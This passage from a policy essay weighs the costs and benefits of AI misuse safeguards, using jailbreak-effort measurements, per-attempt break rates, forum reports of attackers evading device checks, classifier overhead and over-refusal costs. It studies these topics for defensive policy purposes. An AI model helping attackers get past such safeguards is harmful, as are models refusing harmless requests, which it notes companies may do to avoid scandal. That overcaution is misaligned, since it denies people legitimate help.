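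### Volume fraud

Suppose fraudsters who use a company's model cost their victims $100 million a year. A safeguard blocks 80% of attempts, and 70% of the blocked fraudsters switch to another method that is 90% as effective. The safeguard then prevents $100 million × 0.8 × (1 − 0.7 × 0.9) = $29.6 million of harm a year, before subtracting its own cost.

If the safeguards cost $10 million a year, they look like a bargain. But the company also has to ask how much extra blocking the last few million dollars bought, because the table assumes that each improvement in blocking costs more than the one before.

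| Yearly cost (C + E) | Share blocked (b) | Harm averted | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 million | 0.50 | $18.5 million | $16.5 million |
| $5 million | 0.70 | $25.9 million | $20.9 million |
| $10 million | 0.80 | $29.6 million | $19.6 million |
| $20 million | 0.85 | $31.5 million | $11.5 million |

Raising safeguard spending from $5 million to $10 million averts another $3.7 million of harm, which isn't worth the extra $5 million. If the fraudsters' alternatives were only 30% as effective, the same increase would avert $7.9 million and be worth making. The right budget therefore depends on other companies' models as well as the company's own.

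Like σ, b should be weighted by harm, because a filter may catch mostly clumsy attackers. If the blocked 80% of attempts would have done only 30% of the harm, the safeguard averts $11.1 million of harm instead of $29.6 million.

### A rare catastrophe

For a catastrophe, H is the yearly probability multiplied by the loss. If an attack would cause $10 trillion in losses, a safeguard that lowers its probability by a tenth is worth $100 million a year if the probability was initially 0.01% a year, and $10 billion a year if it was 1%.

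Since we can't tell from fraud data which probability is closer to the truth, it may help to calculate the probability at which a safeguard breaks even. A safeguard that costs $50 million a year and lowers the probability by a tenth pays for itself if the probability is above 0.005% a year, or one in 20,000. People who disagree about the exact probability may still agree on whether it is above that threshold.

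With a loss this large, almost any spending can look justified, so a regulator should also compare the safeguard with other ways to reduce the same risk. If spending $50 million to detect outbreaks early would lower the expected loss by a fifth, that should come before the safeguard.

### The 37% rule

Economists have a well-known result about how much a firm should spend on security. In 2002, Gordon and Loeb, in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, considered a firm that protects its own information and wants to maximise

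(v − S(z, v))·L − z

A firm should increase its security spending until another dollar lowers its expected loss from a breach by exactly a dollar. *Investing in Cybersecurity* explains that, for two broad classes of functions relating spending to the remaining chance of a breach, this amount never exceeds 1/e, or about 37%, of the expected loss with no spending, which is the chance of a breach times the loss it would cause.

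The ceiling is easiest to see if every dollar removes the same fraction, k, of the remaining risk. The expected loss after spending z is then v·L·e^(−kz), and the best spending is z\* = ln(k·v·L)/k. As a share of the original expected loss, v·L, that is ln(x)/x, where x = k·v·L. This share reaches its maximum of 1/e when x = e. For example, a firm that expects to lose $10 million a year, and whose first $1 million of security would remove 39% of that loss, should spend about $3.2 million.

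Gordon and Loeb also found that a firm may do better to protect moderately vulnerable information, because the most vulnerable information can be too expensive to defend. This fits AI companies quite well. For example, a company would have to refuse huge numbers of innocent people to block scammers' translation requests.

The 37% figure fits misuse safeguards badly, because in the model the firm that pays for security also suffers the loss. A bank can also secure its own records without turning away customers, so there is no E. The model leaves out attackers who move to another firm and do the same damage there.

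The two classes of S also assume that the first dollars spent achieve the most. A safeguard that delays attackers may achieve almost nothing until the delay is longer than they are willing to wait. Suppose the only effective version costs 60% of the expected loss and prevents 90% of that loss. Buying it leaves society better off by 30% of the expected loss, even though the cost is well above the 37% ceiling.

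### What attackers say about safeguards

The share a safeguard blocks doesn't stay fixed, because attackers look for ways around it. The best evidence from attackers themselves comes from the forum users, who complained that jailbreaks became scarce after late 2024 and stopped working within days.

Hughes and colleagues argue that even safeguards people can bypass fairly easily add enough friction to stop them from building large operations. In 2026, forum users were still very interested in jailbreaks, which had become more elaborate. They also talked much more about using banks of phones and special internet connections to get bots past technology companies' device checks. This suggests that such checks cost attackers something and that some are willing to pay.

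Secrecy could explain part of the scarcity. Someone with a working jailbreak has good reason not to post it, because the AI company may see it and block it. But secrecy doesn't explain why the posted jailbreaks stopped working so quickly.

Prices might be a better measure. In spring 2023, one forum user was selling sexual images of real women, made with AI from ordinary photos, at $1 each or $40 for 50. Hughes and colleagues suggest that changes in such prices could show whether image safeguards are working, since few people would pay for images that a mainstream product made for free. Grok made them for free in early January 2026, so prices should have dropped then and recovered after X's restrictions. A researcher with access to the forum archive could check this. Price changes over longer periods are harder to interpret, because better open-weight image models would also lower prices.

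Safeguards may still fail to stop determined attackers. Hughes and colleagues write that safeguards "do not and cannot deter motivated attackers". Anthropic reports that sophisticated groups test its safeguards continuously, and some of the hackers it caught had worked for weeks using stolen keys.

### What a jailbreak costs

Professional testers can measure the effort more directly. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares two leading models released six months apart. In tests covering biological misuse, an expert needed ten minutes to find a universal jailbreak (one that works for many harmful requests) for the first model and more than seven hours for the second.

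Protection was much weaker elsewhere. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk given the same month, Davies (2025) put the effort needed for a jailbreak at five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content. The institute had found a universal jailbreak in every system it tested.

Bounties and contests show how much effort the same work takes a wider group of people. In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to attack a version of Claude protected by new classifiers. The 339 participants spent an estimated 3,700 hours on it, and four of them passed all eight levels. Anthropic paid the winners $55,000, or about $15 for each hour that all the participants worked. The group spent about 925 hours per winner, compared with the institute's seven hours. The systems were different, but skill probably explains much of the gap, and a criminal who can hire an expert would face the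 lower number of hours.

More recent tests show large differences between companies. The non-profit FAR.AI estimated what an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that breaking the safeguards on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300 each, while the testers did not break those on Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. An attacker with more money or time might still have succeeded against those two.

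Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the chance that one attempt breaks a model's safeguards. For chemical weapons in November 2026, that chance was 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have an even chance of success after about 50 attempts on the first model and 12 on the second. If the company closed his account after five attempts, his chance would be 7% on the first and 25% on the second. Account bans therefore make a classifier more effective, at least until he opens another account.

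How long a jailbreak lasts matters as much as how hard it is to find. Suppose the hypothetical scam crew that earns $5,000 a month needed a jailbreak that takes an expert seven hours to find at $50 an hour, or $350. If each jailbreak lasted a week, the crew would pay about $1,500 a month. If the AI company fixed each one after two days, the crew would pay $5,250 a month and lose money. But 20 crews that shared the cost would pay only about $260 each a month. And most scam crews don't need a jailbreak, because models don't normally refuse to translate a message.

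To fix jailbreaks quickly, companies need people to report them. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Gleave complains that companies dispute how serious the reports are, set their own deadlines and don't promise to act. Researchers may also break a company's rules just by looking for jailbreaks. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which does this kind of testing, and so has both relevant experience and an interest in how companies treat researchers.

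### Compare the costs each safeguard raises

Safeguards raise different costs, so the best choice depends on which cost limits the attacker.

| Safeguard | What becomes more expensive for attackers | Main cost to everyone else | Works badly against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals and classifiers | Getting a useful answer | Computing power and wrongly refused requests | Requests that look innocent |
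| Account-level detection | Replacing accounts and lost work | Investigators' time, lost privacy and wrongful bans | Stolen access |
| Identity checks | Opening each account | Users' time and anonymity | Attackers who need only one account |
| Verified access | Reaching the least restricted models | Screening, and defenders who don't qualify | Theft from a verified user |
| Protection of customers' keys | Computing power at someone else's expense | Customers' time and some interrupted service | Attackers with their own accounts |
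| Staged release | Waiting for new abilities | Delayed sales and benefits | Rivals' models |

Classifiers have become much cheaper to run. Anthropic's early 2025 classifiers, which guarded mainly against chemical and biological misuse, added 23.7% to computing costs and raised the share of ordinary traffic that Claude refused by 0.38 percentage points. In January 2026, Anthropic described a version that added about 1% to computing costs and refused 0.05% of ordinary traffic.

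Even a low rate of false refusals matters for a popular product. Suppose a service handles 100 million conversations a day and each false refusal wastes 50 cents' worth of a user's time. E is then about $69 million a year at a false refusal rate of 0.38%, and about $9 million at 0.05%. The fraud safeguard that averted $29.6 million would not be worth having at the first rate but might be at the second. A fraud filter would probably have a higher false refusal rate than either, because fraud looks so much like ordinary business.

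Safeguards disrupt legitimate users least when they block requests that have few innocent uses. The UK AI Security Institute gives this as one reason why protection against biological misuse has improved more than other protection. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index that scores models both on refusing harmful requests and on answering harmless ones, with more weight on refusals. For now it covers only harms that nearly everyone condemns and that have no legitimate use, so it leaves out many of the cases where false refusals do the most damage. Any such weighting also implies a judgement about how many false refusals are acceptable for each harmful request blocked, and that number should be higher for a request to build a bomb than for a request to write a spam email.

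A flagged conversation is also weak evidence about the person who started it. If one conversation in 100,000 is misuse, and a classifier catches 80% of misuse while flagging 0.05% of everything else, 98% of the conversations it flags are innocent. Account-level detection can do better because investigators see many conversations, payment details and links to other accounts. They can ban someone whose individual requests all looked harmless.

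Identity checks mostly hurt attackers who need many accounts. For a fraudster who opens 500 a week, a ten-minute check adds 83 hours of work a week, or about two full-time employees. But if ten million ordinary people open accounts in a year and value their time at $15 an hour, the same check costs them $25 million. A company can avoid most of that cost by checking only people who want to use a lot of the service or its riskiest features.

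Verified access reduces the cost of a strict filter to legitimate users. In November 2026, Anthropic released one underlying model in two forms, according to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards against misuse in hacking and biology, while organisations in cybersecurity and biomedical research can apply for Mythos. Suppose a strict hacking filter costs legitimate users $30 million a year, of which security staff bear $20 million. If verifying these staff and exempting them from the filter costs $3 million, E falls to $10 million and the total is $13 million, so the company can afford to keep the filter strict for everyone else. However, a verified account is worth more to a thief than an ordinary one, and small organisations may need the model just as much but be unable to prove who they are.

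Protecting keys is an unusual safeguard because the AI company may profit from failing to do it. If a thief runs up a $1 million bill on a customer's key and the customer has to pay, the company counts the stolen use as sales. Having to refund the money would give the company a strong reason to introduce spending limits and look for sudden changes in use. American law has long capped what cardholders owe for fraudulent credit card charges at $50, which gives card companies a similar reason to look for fraud.

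Staged release costs the company sales and delays the benefits for everyone else. In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers. He said the classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require" (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). The low overhead and refusal rates from January may therefore not be enough for the newest models. Anthropic had separately delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model* (2026).

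### Almost no misuse of Fable and Mythos

Anthropic has one piece of evidence that its strongest safeguards work. In the operations it described in September 2026, attackers used its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. The company found no malicious cyber activity on Fable or Mythos, and the only misuse it found involving them was one case of illicit distillation, in which someone trains another model on Claude's answers.

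The safeguards may well be part of the reason, especially since Fable 5 also held in FAR.AI's test. But the report covers December 2025 to August 2026, and these models were new. Mythos Preview appeared in April, and at first only selected organisations could use it. Suppose, for illustration, that Anthropic published 30 cases and that Fable and Mythos accounted for 5% of the use that could have included attackers. Even if their safeguards made no difference, there would be a 21% chance that none of the 30 cases involved either model.

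Attackers could also have preferred the other models because they were cheaper and good enough. And the people most likely to get past strong safeguards may be the hardest to catch. Anthropic could provide a better test by publishing each model's rate of confirmed misuse per million conversations over the same number of months after release.

### Who pays and who benefits

The AI company pays for its safeguards, but most of the harm they prevent would have fallen on other people. Economists call harm to outsiders an externality, and it usually leads companies to spend too little on prevention.

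In the fraud example, society does best if the company spends $5 million on safeguards. Suppose the company pays for all the safeguards but bears only 20% of the harm, through lawsuits and damage to its reputation. The first $2 million saves it $3.7 million. The next $3 million saves it only about $1.5 million, so it stops at $2 million. If it bears 10% of the harm, even the first $2 million isn't worth spending.

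Companies sometimes have reasons to spend more than this. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes a "Race to the Top" in which one company's good practices attract staff, customers and favourable press, so its rivals copy those practices. He says that when job candidates told other companies they had chosen Anthropic because of a particular practice, those companies nearly always became more interested in it. Amodei has an interest in telling this story, but it is plausible because AI researchers are scarce and many of them care about safety.

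It hasn't made the companies equally careful, though. FAR.AI's results differed widely among four leading models, and the UK AI Security Institute found almost no relationship between how capable a model was and how well it resisted attack (R² = 0.097). The institute concluded that protection depends mostly on how much effort a company puts into it, so a company with weak safeguards has probably chosen to spend less on them.

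A company can also refuse too many requests. If a scandal would cost it more than annoying a million users, it may block harmless questions to avoid the scandal. Competition limits this because annoyed users can leave.

### Liability and shared standards

If the law made AI companies pay for the harm done with their models, they would have more reason to prevent it, but the right amount is hard to set. Suppose a court charged the company in the fraud example for all the fraud committed with its model. The company would then spend $10 million on safeguards, because going from $5 million to $10 million would lower its legal bill by $10 million. That is too much from society's point of view, since 63% of the blocked fraud moves elsewhere. A perfect rule would charge the company only for the harm its model adds, but courts would struggle to work that out when even victims often don't know whether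 a scammer used AI.

Liability also works poorly for the largest harms. A company worth $1 trillion can't pay $10 trillion in damages, so it would ignore at least 90% of the loss when deciding how much to spend on safeguards. It might also be unable to insure against the rest.

With a shared standard, nobody has to calculate the damages afterwards, and a blocked attacker can't simply move to a less careful company. FAR.AI published a "Minimal Standard for Safeguards" with its leaderboard and built it entirely from defences that other developers already use, so it is hard for a company to claim that the standard is impossible to meet. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, has proposed a common scale for rating how serious a jailbreak is. According to *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026), the ratings depend on how much a jailbreak adds to what an attacker can do, how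 widely it works and how easy it is to use. A common scale could settle some of the arguments about severity that Gleave complains of, though it wouldn't force anyone to fix the jailbreaks.

Voluntary standards still leave each company free to save money by ignoring them. In June 2026, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei called for mandatory testing for cyber, biological and other risks, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). By November he was proposing legislation that would also require outside audits and risk assessments. Large companies can afford these requirements more easily than small ones, so his proposals could help Anthropic as well as the public. That possible advantage is a reason to apply the strictest rules only to the most capable models, not to reject the proposals.

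### The open-weight objection

The main objection to both liability and standards is that attackers can use open-weight models instead. Davies says these are about 15 times easier to jailbreak than closed ones, and *Security Stress Test*, a study of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, points out that developers can't repair them after release. Strict rules for closed models could also push some honest users towards open ones.

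The objection is strongest for routine fraud. Suppose 90% of blocked fraudsters switch to an open-weight model that serves them just as well. The best choice in the fraud table is then to spend $2 million, which averts $5 million in harm. Spending $5 million averts $7 million, so the extra $3 million averts only $2 million more. Better open-weight models are therefore a reason to spend less on blocking ordinary text, but not necessarily to spend nothing.

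Attackers who want the most advanced abilities still have to wait several months for an open-weight model with comparable abilities. The UK AI Security Institute calls such a delay an "adaptation buffer" because defenders can use it to prepare. The delay only postpones the harm if defenders don't use it.

Governments could also require developers to test a model before releasing its weights, though one country's rules won't bind developers in another. Developers might make a model safer by filtering dangerous material out of its training data, so a jailbreak would reveal less. The institute has seen early evidence that this works, but doesn't yet know how well filtering can remove dangerous skills without removing useful ones.

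Where open-weight models are good enough for attackers, additional spending may prevent more harm outside the AI industry. For example, the FBI's warnings to people caught in cryptocurrency scams saved them an estimated $60,000 each. AI companies can help by quickly passing details of scam accounts and likely victims to banks and the police, because fraudsters have to get their money out whichever model they use.
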